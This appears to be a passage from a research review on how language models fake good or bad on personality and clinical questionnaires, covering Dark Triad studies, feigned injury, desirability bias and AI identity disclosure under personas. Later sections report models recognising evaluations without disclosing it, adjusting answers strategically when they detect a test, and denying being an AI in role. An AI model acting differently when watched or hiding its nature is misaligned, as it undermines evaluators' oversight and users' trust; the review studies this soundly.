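The human comparison group changed from students to working adults, who have been through job applications and probably have a better idea of what employers want. That would narrow a model's lead even if the model performed as before. The models changed too. GPT-4 did far better than most of its competitors in the first study, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another, even when both are called ChatGPT. The later experiments also measured different traits. Since so much changed at once, the studies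 cannot show which difference was responsible.

Scoring may matter as much as any of these. On many tests, a higher score on a desirable trait is always better, so the best strategy is to agree with every admirable statement. An employer may instead compare applicants with a target profile. Suppose the ideal candidate scores 4.0 out of 5 on assertiveness. A model that scores 4.9 would beat a person who scores 3.8 if higher were better, but the person is much closer to the target, missing it by 0.2 points while the model misses it by 0.9.

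*The truth about AI and personality tests*, from Thomas.co, describes a trial that used this kind of scoring. AI-generated answers and human fakers got similar ratings, and people who already held the job did better than the average for either group. Both kinds of faker correctly presented a salesperson as competitive but were less accurate about some other traits, which suggests that they relied on stereotypes. Thomas sells personality tests and has an interest in showing that they are hard to fake, but the finding fits the rest of the evidence. Models are good at identifying what people generally admire, which helps less when a particular job calls for a different answer.

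There is little sign so far that any of this has changed real applicants' scores. Akhtar cites a 2026 study by Dabdoub and Pool, who examined more than a million applicants' scores on one personality test and two cognitive tests over the 27 months before and after the release of ChatGPT. The changes were close to zero and went in no consistent direction. Dabdoub and Pool point out that the cognitive test was timed and the personality test showed one item at a time, which makes it inconvenient to copy questions into a chatbot. A small amount of cheating would also barely change the average. If 5 percent of applicants had used a model and gained a full standard deviation, the average would have risen by only 0.05 standard deviations.

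These comparisons are also getting old. No one appears to have published a repeat of the job-test experiments on models released in 2026. GPT-4's scores show that a model could outscore most students several years ago, and newer models may well do better on the traits and formats that models handled poorly then. The closest recent work is the September 2026 study by Popa and colleagues, which used job selection as one of its settings but measured dark traits and had no human comparison group taking the same test.

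## Experiments on dark traits and feigned illness

Job tests reward a good impression, so they give little evidence about whether a model will make itself look bad when doing so would benefit it. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 address this question. Popa and colleagues measured the Dark Triad in seven models and placed them in job and court settings. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models with students instructed to feign an injury.

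### Job and court settings

Popa and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Grok 4.3, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 2.5. They tested no Anthropic models, and the only Google model was Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Each model answered about 1,000 TRAIT scenarios for each of the three traits, and its score was the percentage of high-trait choices.

The models answered the full set after each of five introductions. In the baseline, they were told that their answers were private and that nobody would judge them. The other four introductions described an assessment and what depended on it, but did not specify what impression to give.

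| Condition | Situation | What the assessment will help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Fake-good, job | Selection for a post at a psychological treatment center | Whether the respondent suits a healthcare setting |
| Fake-good, court | Psychological evaluation for a judicial review | Whether the respondent is ready to return to society |
| Fake-bad, job | Selection of a senior leader to restructure an organization | Whether the respondent suits a role that involves harming employees' interests |
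| Fake-bad, court | Forensic evaluation after a serious legal incident | Whether the case leads to severe punishment or to clinical treatment |

At baseline, the median score was higher for Machiavellianism than for narcissism. Most models scored close to zero on psychopathy, though a few, such as Mistral Large 3, scored high. Psychopathy scores had far more room to rise than to fall, as they do when people answer honestly.

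Scores mostly fell in the fake-good settings, as expected. In the job setting, Machiavellianism and narcissism scores fell for most models, and psychopathy scores fell for all seven, though some were already near the minimum. The effects were smaller in the court setting, where a few Machiavellianism and narcissism scores stayed level or rose slightly, and psychopathy scores rose for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3.

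Results in the fake-bad settings were less consistent. Most models scored higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism in the job setting, but results in the court setting were mixed. Psychopathy scores rose in some models, barely changed in many, and fell in others.

Popa and colleagues ran 84 significance tests, one for each combination of model, trait and setting, and corrected for the number of tests. Machiavellianism and narcissism again changed most consistently. Each test used 1,000 items, so a statistically significant change could still be small.

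In people, faking bad usually moves dark trait scores further than faking good does, but these models responded more reliably to the settings that favored a good impression. Their scores had more room to rise than to fall, so a lack of room can't explain the difference. Popa and colleagues considered whether the fake-bad settings offered too weak or unclear an incentive, or whether the models' training discouraged antisocial answers.

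### Explicit instructions to look bad

A follow-up experiment repeated the fake-bad conditions with explicit instructions. The job prompt now told the model to project a "ruthless strategic profile" and show it was ready to make decisions that hurt employees. The court prompt told it to simulate severe psychological deficits in order to get treatment instead of punishment.

In the job setting, most models' scores rose by more than 70 percentage points on both Machiavellianism and narcissism, and some came close to the maximum. Psychopathy scores also rose a lot in several models, but less uniformly. The court instructions produced smaller but still substantial increases.

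Most models still answered nearly every item, but GPT-4.1 left up to 61.1 percent unanswered. Its remaining answers showed some of the largest increases of any model, though the size of its shift is very uncertain because so many items went unanswered. Grok 4.3 had 7.5 to 20.9 percent of answers missing in the court setting, depending on the trait, and Qwen 2.5 had 12.0 percent missing on psychopathy.

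Popa and colleagues interpret the missing answers as a sign of safety mechanisms. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether the model declined or a separate filter intervened. *The Average Patient* shows how much a filter can affect the data. On an eating disorder questionnaire, the cloud platform blocked 53 to 58 of the 450 prompts sent to each OpenAI model before the model had produced anything. In simulated interviews, the filter also removed most of Llama 3.3's replies to a question about suicidal thoughts. In a direct test, it blocked even a denial that repeated the question's wording. A missing answer is therefore not always a refusal by the model, and the blocked text may have been harmless.

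### What the prompts actually rewarded

In the explicit experiment, the models produced high Dark Triad scores, so inability does not explain the weak results under implicit framing. The rest of the interpretation is less certain, because the prompts differed in more than how clearly they asked for a bad impression.

The explicit job prompt asks for a ruthless strategic profile, which comes close to naming Machiavellianism. A 70-point rise under this prompt shows that the models could recognize the Machiavellian options and would choose them on request. It is much weaker evidence of how they would work out for themselves which bad impression was useful.

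The narcissism result is harder to explain, since the prompt did not mention grandiosity or a need for admiration. The models may associate ruthless executives with vanity. Or they may have picked the nastier option in every scenario, regardless of the trait it was meant to measure, and this would raise all three scores.

The Dark Triad is a poor fit for the court prompt because it does not measure impairment. Someone pretending to be severely unwell might claim to be confused, frightened or unable to plan. These claims don't require manipulative answers, and admitting to careful scheming would undermine the act. Psychopathy is a partial exception because it includes impulsivity, but it also includes callousness and low anxiety, which would be unlikely to persuade a court to be lenient. A model that feigned illness skilfully might therefore leave most of its Dark Triad answers unchanged.

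This makes it hard to accept the conclusion that job settings have a stronger influence than court settings. Popa and colleagues suggest that employment offers a clearer and more familiar reason for strategic self-presentation. That may be true, but they also asked for something the questionnaire measures in the job setting and something it mostly doesn't in the court setting. To compare the settings fairly, they would need to ask for the same profile in both, or use a questionnaire suited to each.

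The implicit job condition also may not be a fake-bad condition. In Walker and MacCann's experiment, students faked bad because they didn't want the job, but here the respondent is a candidate for a leadership post and presumably does want it. If the employer values ruthlessness, appearing ruthless is a way of faking good. The closer human parallel is Furnham's experiment, in which people presented themselves as the ideal librarian or banker.

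Seen this way, the rises in Machiavellianism are still informative. Most models gave more ruthless answers when applying to restructure an organization, without being told to. But an employer planning layoffs might also value a leader who treats people decently, while hardly anyone would want callousness at the treatment center. Models could respond more weakly to the restructuring job simply because what the employer wants is less obvious.

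The choice of baseline adds to the difficulty. All four settings involve an evaluation, while the baseline promises that there won't be one. Suppose that any evaluation makes a model more careful. A model might score 30 percent on Machiavellianism in the private baseline, 20 percent for the treatment center and 28 percent for the restructuring job (these figures are invented). Measured from the baseline, the fake-bad setting, the restructuring job, seems to have failed because the score fell by 2 points. Yet the model scored 8 points higher for that job than for the treatment center. Comparing the two job settings directly removes the baseline from the calculation, but the jobs themselves still differ.

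### Is it easier for models to look good or bad?

When a situation only implied what would be advantageous, the models lowered their dark-trait scores more consistently than they raised them. When told outright to look bad, they raised their scores by far more than most of them could have lowered them. Part of this difference comes from low baseline scores, as it does in people.

Popa and colleagues did not run an explicit fake-good condition to compare with the explicit fake-bad results. Explicit fake-good instructions might also have lowered scores further, at least in models whose scores could still fall. Okada and colleagues did give such instructions, but to models that were playing assigned characters and answering a Big Five questionnaire. Comparing the two studies therefore can't show whether models fake good or fake bad more easily.

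A better experiment would keep the job the same and change only whether the respondent wants it. It would include explicit and implicit versions of both conditions, and an evaluation in which neither a good nor a bad impression has an advantage. The questionnaire would need to measure traits on which the models ordinarily score near the middle. If the scores still fell more readily than they rose, a preference for approved answers would be a more convincing explanation. Even then, attributing that preference to safety training would require comparing models before and after the training.

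### Feigning an injury for money

*The Average Patient* studied feigned illness with a questionnaire on 20 post-traumatic symptoms, each rated from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"), for a maximum total of 80. The human answers came from a public dataset by Boskovic and Giromini on three groups of university students. Sixty-nine students had suffered a real psychological or physical injury. Another 46 had no injury and answered honestly. The remaining 39 also had no injury but were told to imagine that one would get them a tuition deduction they weren't entitled to, and that "no one would ever find out".

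The 17 models played all three kinds of student, 60 times each. They included GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4.1-fast, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. As feigners, the models had to answer as if they were injured, so as to get the deduction.

The study measures exaggeration as the difference between the feigning role and the genuine patient role. Each model played both roles, whereas the human comparison is between feigners and students who had really been injured. The table gives the human result and results for a selection of the models.

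| Respondent | Change in total score | Change in share of "extremely" answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | −3.1 | −6.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | +28.6 | +80.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +24.0 | +71.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +18.8 | +18.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +14.3 | +26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | +12.7 | +34.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +3.8 | +6.8 |
| GPT-4o | −2.4 | −5.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −14.1 | +5.4 |

Fifteen of the 17 models raised both their total score and their share of "extremely" answers when feigning. GPT-5-mini's share rose by 80.8 percentage points, so it must have answered "extremely" to at least four-fifths of the items.

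The human feigners reported an average of 14.4 symptoms, compared with 8.9 for the honest uninjured students and 14.0 for the injured students. They therefore stopped at about the level of a real patient. Someone making a false claim has good reason to do this, because an extreme set of symptoms may attract suspicion. Most of the models went well past the level they had given to a genuine patient.

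The human figure is imprecise because it comes from only 39 feigners. The 95 percent interval for the change in their total runs from −10.5 to +3.7, so a small rise is possible, and GPT-4o-mini may not differ much from people on this measure. The larger increases are well outside the interval. All 39 feigners were students aged about 21 who were faking for one particular reward, so people seeking compensation for an accident might exaggerate more.

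GPT-5.4-mini's total was lower because in 22 of 59 trials it ignored the instruction to feign and answered as an uninjured student. GPT-5-mini did something similar when it was allowed to reason before answering. Its total in the feigning role was then 37.1 to 55.2 points below its patient total, with the largest gap at the highest reasoning setting. The model may have been avoiding a fraudulent claim, or it may have misunderstood the role; the scores fit either explanation.

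Unlike GPT-4.1's missing answers, this kind of noncompliance leaves a complete questionnaire, so a researcher who looked only at average scores might mistake it for poor or restrained feigning. Reading some of the individual questionnaires would reveal the error. The other three models that the study tested with more reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2.5, still raised their totals when feigning.

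### Comparing people and models with the same total

Students can reach the same total score in different ways. One can score 20 by rating all 20 symptoms as 1, and another by rating five symptoms as 4 and the rest as 0. The second student answers "not at all" for 75 percent of the symptoms, while the first never does. Comparing respondents with different totals would confuse such differences in pattern with differences in severity, so *The Average Patient* matched each questionnaire to one from an injured student with the same or nearest available total.

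The human feigners answered "not at all" 27.9 percent of the time, compared with 31.2 percent for the injured students matched to them, a ratio of 0.90 (interval 0.75 to 1.03). An analysis that allowed for differences between items suggested that the feigners did deny symptoms somewhat less often than real patients. Still, they came close to the right mixture of present and absent symptoms.

The models did not, even when playing genuine patients. The highest ratio was 0.37, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 never answered "not at all" in 60 questionnaires, although the matched patients chose it for 6.9 percent of their answers. These ratios describe the patient role, so they are separate evidence from the increases in the feigning role. Together, the ratios and the increases suggest that the models' picture of a patient was already too uniform, and that the instruction to feign made it more severe.

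The matching has its own weakness, because many of the models' totals were high and few real patients had totals that high. Each model's 60 questionnaires were compared with only 14 to 24 different patients, and one patient was used up to 18 times. This particularly affects the classifier the study trained to tell the groups apart, which distinguished 16 of the 17 models from real patients but did not detect the human feigners. With so few patients, that failure is weak evidence that the feigners' answers were indistinguishable from real ones.

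An existing index of exaggeration, which counts extreme answers to symptoms that people rarely report as severe, did no better. It flagged 11.6 percent of the injured students but only 5.1 percent of the feigners. It flagged none of the patients played by 14 of the models, because those patients rated too many symptoms as moderate rather than extreme.

### Extreme characters that resemble one another

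Models also exaggerate symptoms when they aren't asked to deceive anyone. In *The Average Patient*, the same 17 models played people with mild, moderate, moderately severe or severe depression and filled in a nine-item questionnaire. The median totals were 12, 17, 21 and 25. A score of 5 to 9 counts as mild and 10 to 14 as moderate, so a typical "mild" patient scored as moderate and a typical "moderate" one as moderately severe. Some of the excess in the feigning experiment may come from the same tendency to overstate the severity of illness.

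The simulated patients were also too similar. At total scores from 15 to 24, questionnaires from two real people with the same total differed 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two from the same model. The study's explanation is that a model gives each symptom the level typical of the named condition and severity, which produces an average patient with nearly every symptom to a middling degree. Warning the models that questionnaires contain checks for exaggeration hardly changed this, reducing the number of symptoms they reported by 0.03 to 0.37 out of nine.

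Models seem to treat bad character in much the same way. A team led by Nuermaimaiti Wubuli gave moral dilemmas to 404 people in China and collected 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, as described in Beautiful Minds' *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*. The models played characters high in one of four dark traits (the Dark Triad plus sadism) or one of three benevolent traits. The team's method separately measured sensitivity to moral norms, concern for consequences, and a general preference for doing nothing.

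People higher in Machiavellianism and sadism were less sensitive to norms. The models reproduced the direction of this effect, but their dark characters had almost no sensitivity to norms. The four kinds of dark character also gave almost the same responses, even though the researchers had supplied background on how the traits differ. The benevolent characters were just as hard to tell apart.

The comparison with people may exaggerate how extreme the models were. The human sample presumably included few people who were very high in psychopathy or sadism, while the prompts asked for high levels. Comparing the models with the highest-scoring people would be fairer. But this objection doesn't explain why the models gave the same answers when playing a narcissist as when playing a sadist. That finding may explain the explicit job results. If a model has one general-purpose bad character, a request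 for ruthlessness will raise its narcissism score as well.

An earlier paper, *When AI "possesses" personality* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that GPT-4 and ERNIE 4.0 could both simulate different levels of good and evil character. Good traits mattered more than evil ones to how well the models' moral judgments agreed with those of 370 people. This would make sense if the models portrayed evil characters more crudely than good ones, but agreement on moral judgments is not a direct test of that.

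More detailed prompts may help models produce more varied answers. In simulated interviews, *The Average Patient* gave models a real survey respondent's symptom profile, which restored half to two-thirds of the variation in those profiles. Telling a model that people with the same severity differ had much less effect on its questionnaire answers. An instruction to look as bad as possible gives even less detail about a particular person, so the model has to supply nearly all of it and will likely produce a stock villain or an average patient.

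## How close default answers lie to the fake-good profile

No published study appears to have directly measured how close a model's default answers are to its fake-good profile by having it answer the same questionnaire as itself in default, honest, fake-good and fake-bad conditions.

Popa and colleagues come closest to testing this, although their baseline promised privacy, their fake-good settings were only implicit, and they had no honest condition. Their results still limit where the baseline can lie. Explicit instructions to seem ruthless raised most models' Machiavellianism and narcissism scores by more than 70 percentage points, which is possible only if the scores started below 30 percent. Even if faking good could lower those scores to zero, the baseline would be more than 70 percent of the way from the fake-bad score to the fake-good one.

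That sounds flattering, but Walker and MacCann's students were at 0.80 and 0.83 on two dark traits when they answered honestly. Not every baseline was close to the fake-good score. Mistral Large 3's psychopathy score started fairly high and fell substantially in both fake-good settings.

Okada and colleagues had explicit honest and fake-good conditions, but only for models playing assigned characters.

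An older approach gives the model a scale designed to catch self-flattering answers, under default instructions only. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) did this with OpenAI's GPT. Compared with human norms, GPT scored high on managing other people's impressions and low on self-deception. The high score is hard to interpret because a model can truthfully deny many everyday human faults. GPT also claimed no knowledge of invented terms on an overclaiming questionnaire. It got a perfect score the first two times, so the study dropped the questionnaire.

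### More questions, more flattering answers

The best-known indirect evidence comes from *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024). Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new chat for each batch. The main experiment had only default conditions, with instructions much like those people get. The table shows GPT-4's average scores on a five-point scale.

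| Trait | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Size of the change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

Without any instruction to fake, GPT-4's scores on all five traits moved in the desirable direction, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. People tested twice shifted less, by an average of 0.70, when researchers told them to fake good. Every other model that Salecha and colleagues tested also shifted, and larger and newer models shifted more.

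A change this large can move the default much closer to the fake-good score. Suppose GPT-4 scored 1.5 on conscientiousness when faking bad and 4.9 when faking good (both figures are invented). Its default would be at 0.51 with one item per prompt and 0.79 with twenty.

Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to the models recognizing that they are taking a personality test. Shown five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. PaLM 2 did so 55 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 45 percent. The researchers also told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey and then showed it a single item. This had about the same effect as showing five items at once, so a longer prompt can't fully explain the shift.

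They checked several other explanations:

- **Memorized wording.** Paraphrased items produced a similar shift. A model could still recognize the trait behind a paraphrase, however, and *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) warns that models familiar with an inventory may reproduce the profile that the scientific literature leads them to expect.
- **Question order.** Three ways of ordering the items gave nearly the same result.
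- **Agreeing with everything.** When the researchers reworded every item to describe the opposite of its trait, the shift shrank to 0.54 human standard deviations but did not disappear. If the models had only been agreeing more, this version should have made them look worse.

The one-item scores are not necessarily more candid. They range from 2.87 to 3.64 on a scale with a midpoint of 3, and a noncommittal respondent would also score near the midpoint. With more items, GPT-4 may have described itself more favorably, given more definite answers, or both.

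A tendency to agree also makes it risky to compare different models' default answers. An outgoing person agrees with "Make friends easily" and disagrees with "Don't talk a lot", while someone who agrees with everything agrees with both. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) used this contrast to study 56 models. Differences between models mostly reflected a bias towards one end of the answer scale, whereas differences between people mostly reflected the trait. A model may therefore score higher on agreeableness because it agrees more readily with the statements.

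### Symptoms that disappear in a full questionnaire

Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues found a stronger version of the effect with clinical questionnaires in *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025). They first cast ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients, asked about their "early years" and fears, and assured them they could trust the therapist. The models then filled in the questionnaires in the same role, either one item at a time or all at once. The prompt asked them to answer "as honestly as you can", so both formats are closer to an honest condition with a persona than to a default condition.

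The table shows scores for anxiety (out of 21) and for symptoms on a postnatal depression scale (out of 30).

| Model | Anxiety, item by item | Anxiety, all at once | Depression, item by item | Depression, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, extended thinking | 12 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, standard thinking | 7 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| ChatGPT Instant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
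| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 | 12 | 11 |

Khadangi and colleagues report that ChatGPT and Grok often identified the test when they saw the full questionnaire, and describe these models' low scores as strategic. Gemini's anxiety scores rose instead. Another version of Grok still scored 7 for anxiety on the full questionnaire rather than dropping to zero. Parts of the paper's discussion contradict these scores by describing ChatGPT as more anxious when it saw the full questionnaire.

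The therapy role was the same in both formats, so it can't explain the difference by itself. But it may explain why the model reported symptoms in the first place. Weeks of questions about fear and shame invite a model to play a troubled client, and a full page of clinical items may then make it stop. If so, the zeros could reflect the model's usual description of itself as software without symptoms rather than an attempt to look healthy. Naming the test is consistent with either explanation.

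Models respond differently when asked to play the client. ChatGPT Instant reported no anxiety or depression even when given the questionnaire items one at a time, and Claude refused to act as a client or answer the questionnaires as if they described an inner life.

*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) made a similar comparison without the therapy. In April 2025, O'Malley asked four OpenAI models, which the company has since replaced, to answer as "a random member of the public", with no request for honesty or a good impression. Each model completed four health questionnaires 100 times in each format.

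In 14 of 16 comparisons, the answers were significantly healthier when the model was given all the items together. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27, a change of 3.4 human standard deviations, while o1's fell only from 13.5 to 11.2. Both exceptions were on an alcohol questionnaire, where a higher score indicates more drinking. GPT-4o's score barely changed, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 2.5 to 5.2.

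High item-by-item scores and the drop can both occur without a therapy role. All four of O'Malley's models scored at least 13 out of 21 for anxiety when they saw one item at a time. But they were still playing a human, who can plausibly be anxious, so the study doesn't show what a model would report about itself.

O'Malley also considers whether models choose a middle answer when an item has no context. That could explain part of the anxiety and depression results, where the item-by-item averages were at or somewhat above the midpoint. It doesn't fit the alcohol questionnaire, where all four models started well below the midpoint, with averages of 2.5 to 13.1 out of 40. The full questionnaire is also longer and more clinical in tone, and O'Malley acknowledges that his design can't separate these effects from the models recognizing a test.

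Healthier answers did not always come close to the best possible impression. On the full anxiety questionnaire, the four models averaged 7.6 to 10.1, compared with about 3 in the general population. A model told to seem as healthy as possible could presumably have scored much lower.

### How often current models suspect a test

These experiments suggest that a model doesn't have a single default score. Its answers depend on how much the prompt looks like a test, even when the prompt doesn't mention honesty or making an impression. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* cites a related finding by Ye and colleagues that models' answers to direct questions left out less desirable values, such as hedonism, which appeared in their answers to indirect prompts.

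Showing one item at a time may no longer hide the test. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (March 2026), Contreras gave 25 models each item of the Big Five Inventory in a separate conversation. But the prompt called each item "a personality statement", much like the label that shifted GPT-4's answers in the earlier experiment. Even without a label, a rating scale beneath a sentence about someone's character is a strong clue that the item comes from a test.

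Little evidence exists on how often 2026 models recognize questionnaires. Most figures on test recognition come from behavioral audits, in which an evaluator gives the model a situation and examines what it does. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model was internally treating the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were 32 to 36 percent. The post criticizes Anthropic for saying little about how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

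Models often don't mention that they suspect a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Searching questionnaire replies for remarks about being tested will therefore miss most cases.

Recognition of being tested can also grow during a conversation. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), AI characters answered a series of scenarios in one continuous chat and remarked more on being evaluated as it went on. A character written to be wary of exploitation did so the most, and asked whether the evaluator was "cataloging my ethical framework". Each character saw each scenario only once, so this is mainly an illustration.

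None of these percentages can be converted into a shift on a personality scale. A questionnaire is probably easier to recognize than a realistic task, but a model that recognizes it may still answer as it would have anyway. Researchers can address this by measuring the default in more than one format, such as single unlabeled items, single labeled items and the whole questionnaire. Each default should be compared with fake-good and fake-bad scores from the same format, because those scores may also vary by format.

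The format that produces the least flattering answers is not necessarily the honest one. Contreras also wrote statements about language model behaviors, such as adding disclaimers or refusing requests, and had models rate themselves on one statement at a time. He then had 151 people rate samples of the models' actual responses. The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.09, so presenting the statements in isolation did not make the self-descriptions accurate.

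### Where the default leaves room to improve

In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the Big Five Inventory 20 times in a default condition and compared its average scores with published human averages. They ran no honest or faking conditions, so where the default answers fall between the fake-bad and fake-good profiles is unknown. The last column shows where they would fall if GPT-5 scored at the best end of the five-point scale when faking good and at the worst end when faking bad.

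| Trait | GPT-5 | People | Room to improve, in points | Room in human standard deviations | Hypothetical position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.69 | 3.98 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.69 | 3.55 | 0.31 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Agreeableness | 4.27 | 3.66 | 0.73 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| Neuroticism | 2.11 | 3.04 | 1.11 | 1.3 | 0.72 |
| Extraversion | 3.10 | 3.18 | 1.90 | 2.1 | 0.53 |

On conscientiousness, GPT-5's score could rise by at most 0.4 human standard deviations. People's scores rise by nearly 1 standard deviation when they are told to fake good, so GPT-5 will shift less than people do on this scale even if it gives the highest-scoring answer to every question. GPT-4o, which scored 4.12 by default, could rise by almost three times as much as GPT-5. If GPT-5 shifted less than GPT-4o, its higher default score could be the entire reason.

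Default scores for extraversion leave the most room below 5, but a model trying to make a good impression might stop well short of 5, because Okada and colleagues' desirability ratings for some extraversion items were only moderate or close to neutral. If GPT-5 stopped at 4.2, the position of its default score would be 0.66 instead of 0.53. The default score is also less certain for this trait because it varies with item wording. Across Contreras's 25 models, extraversion averaged 3.89 on items worded towards the trait and 3.26 on items worded away from it.

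How much a model could improve its score on each trait also depends on how many items it sees at once. In Salecha and colleagues' study, GPT-4 could have raised its conscientiousness score by 1.75 points when it saw one item, but by only 0.80 points when it saw 20.

On Contreras's own scales, models don't rate themselves near the top on everything. His broadest scale, responsiveness, roughly describes a good assistant that adapts to the user and engages with the request. No model averaged above 3.79 out of 5, and Gemma 3 averaged 1.49, so a fake-good instruction would have plenty of room to raise these scores. On deference, every model scored between 1.01 and 1.98, which leaves little room to seem more independent. But it is less clear which end of that scale looks better, since some users may want an assistant that keeps its opinions to itself.

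How much a model can lower its default scores on undesirable traits and symptoms can vary from almost nothing to nearly the whole scale. Most of Popa and colleagues' models had psychopathy scores near zero, so they could hardly look better. ChatGPT Instant scored zero for anxiety in both of Khadangi and colleagues' formats, but Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 19 out of 21 on the full questionnaire.

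## What a shift or a small gap shows about the model

A language model told to fake good may be able to raise its scores by doing little more than following instructions. It could also use skill at self-presentation, working out what a particular audience wants to hear and adjusting its answers to fit. Either can produce a large shift, so the size of the shift doesn't help distinguish them.

### Skill or obedience

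In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) show how far models can follow instructions about personality. They used 104 adjectives to set each Big Five trait at nine levels in Google's PaLM models, then paired the 45 resulting profiles with 50 short descriptions of a person, such as "I like to remodel homes". The models answered a 300-item questionnaire as each of these 2,250 respondents. A harder version set several traits at once. Flan-PaLM 540B, the largest model, did very well on both versions, while a model with 8 billion parameters managed single traits but did badly on combinations.

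These prompts gave the models a character to play but no audience to impress. A model that can play nine levels of neuroticism on request only has to play the lowest one to follow an explicit fake-good instruction, provided it can identify which end of the scale people prefer.

An obedient model and a skilled one should respond differently when the researcher changes the instruction. An obedient model should move as readily toward an arbitrary target, such as "fairly organized and slightly shy", as toward a flattering one. A skilled model should find a suitable profile when the prompt describes only the audience, change it for a different audience, and stop before the profile becomes implausible. The evidence so far is mixed. Most of the models Popa and colleagues tested lowered their Dark Triad scores for a treatment-center job without being told to. But most of the models that feigned an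 injury exaggerated well beyond their own portrayal of a genuine patient.

A model following instructions to play a role can even leave out a fact that it otherwise reports almost every time. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 open-weight models four questions about their expertise, including how they had acquired their knowledge. With no persona, or as an AI assistant, the models acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8 percent of answers. When the prompt made them a neurosurgeon, financial advisor, small business owner or classical musician, the figure fell to 36.2 percent. Some described medical school and surgical residencies. Ignorance doesn't explain the omission, since the models acknowledged being an AI when they had no such role.

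In a separate experiment, Diep changed the wording of the neurosurgeon prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Answers that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| Added "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
| Added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |
| Replaced "You are" with "You are roleplaying as" | 12.4% |

The general request for honesty made little difference, although most of the answers left out something the models could have said. An honest condition can fail in the same way, so a score under honest instructions that matches the default score does not prove that the default answers were honest. Furnham's honest instruction is closer to Diep's more effective sentence because it is specifically about self-description. But the effect of Diep's sentence varied widely between models, from a fall of 8.0 percentage points to a rise of 89.5.

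A role may also change what a model says about itself without changing much else. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave models an agreeable persona and tested how well different measures predicted whether the persona was in the prompt. Self-rated agreeableness predicted it strongly, with standardized coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4. The models' tendency to change their answer to a moral dilemma to match a user's opinion predicted it weakly, at about −0.05 to 0.32. Serapio-García and colleagues did find that assigned traits carried over into social media posts. The two results are compatible because a post is another way to express a character, while giving in to a user is a decision. A fake-good instruction could likewise improve a model's self-description without changing its decisions.

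### Four explanations for a small gap

A small gap between the default and fake-good scores has at least four possible explanations, and more than one can apply to the same model.

| Explanation | Why the gap is small | What else it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in self-presentation | Training taught the model to describe itself favorably without a request | The model behaves less well than it says, and a well-worded request for candor may lower its scores |
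| Accurate report | Training made the model agreeable and careful, and it reports this correctly | Models with better scores also behave better |
| Stock description | The model repeats a general picture of AI assistants | It describes other assistants in the same way, and different models give similar profiles |
| Ceiling | The scale has no room for a better score | The gap widens on items with more room |

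Han and colleagues provide some evidence that instruction tuning changes how models rate themselves. They compared six base models, which had not been tuned, with the tuned versions of the same models. The tuned models rated themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, while the differences in conscientiousness and extraversion were not significant. These results are consistent with built-in self-presentation, but also with accurate reporting, because the same training changes how a model behaves.

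A ceiling effect is the easiest explanation to check, because a researcher can add items on which the model's default score has room to improve. If the gap is still small on those items, the other three explanations remain possible.

### Why the honest condition can't settle it

The honest condition seems to offer a true score against which to compare the default. But the researcher knows only that the prompt asked for honesty. Write T for the score that would describe the model accurately, and e for the error in each condition. The default score D and the honest score H are then

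D = T + e_D

H = T + e_H

and the difference between them is

D − H = e_D − e_H.

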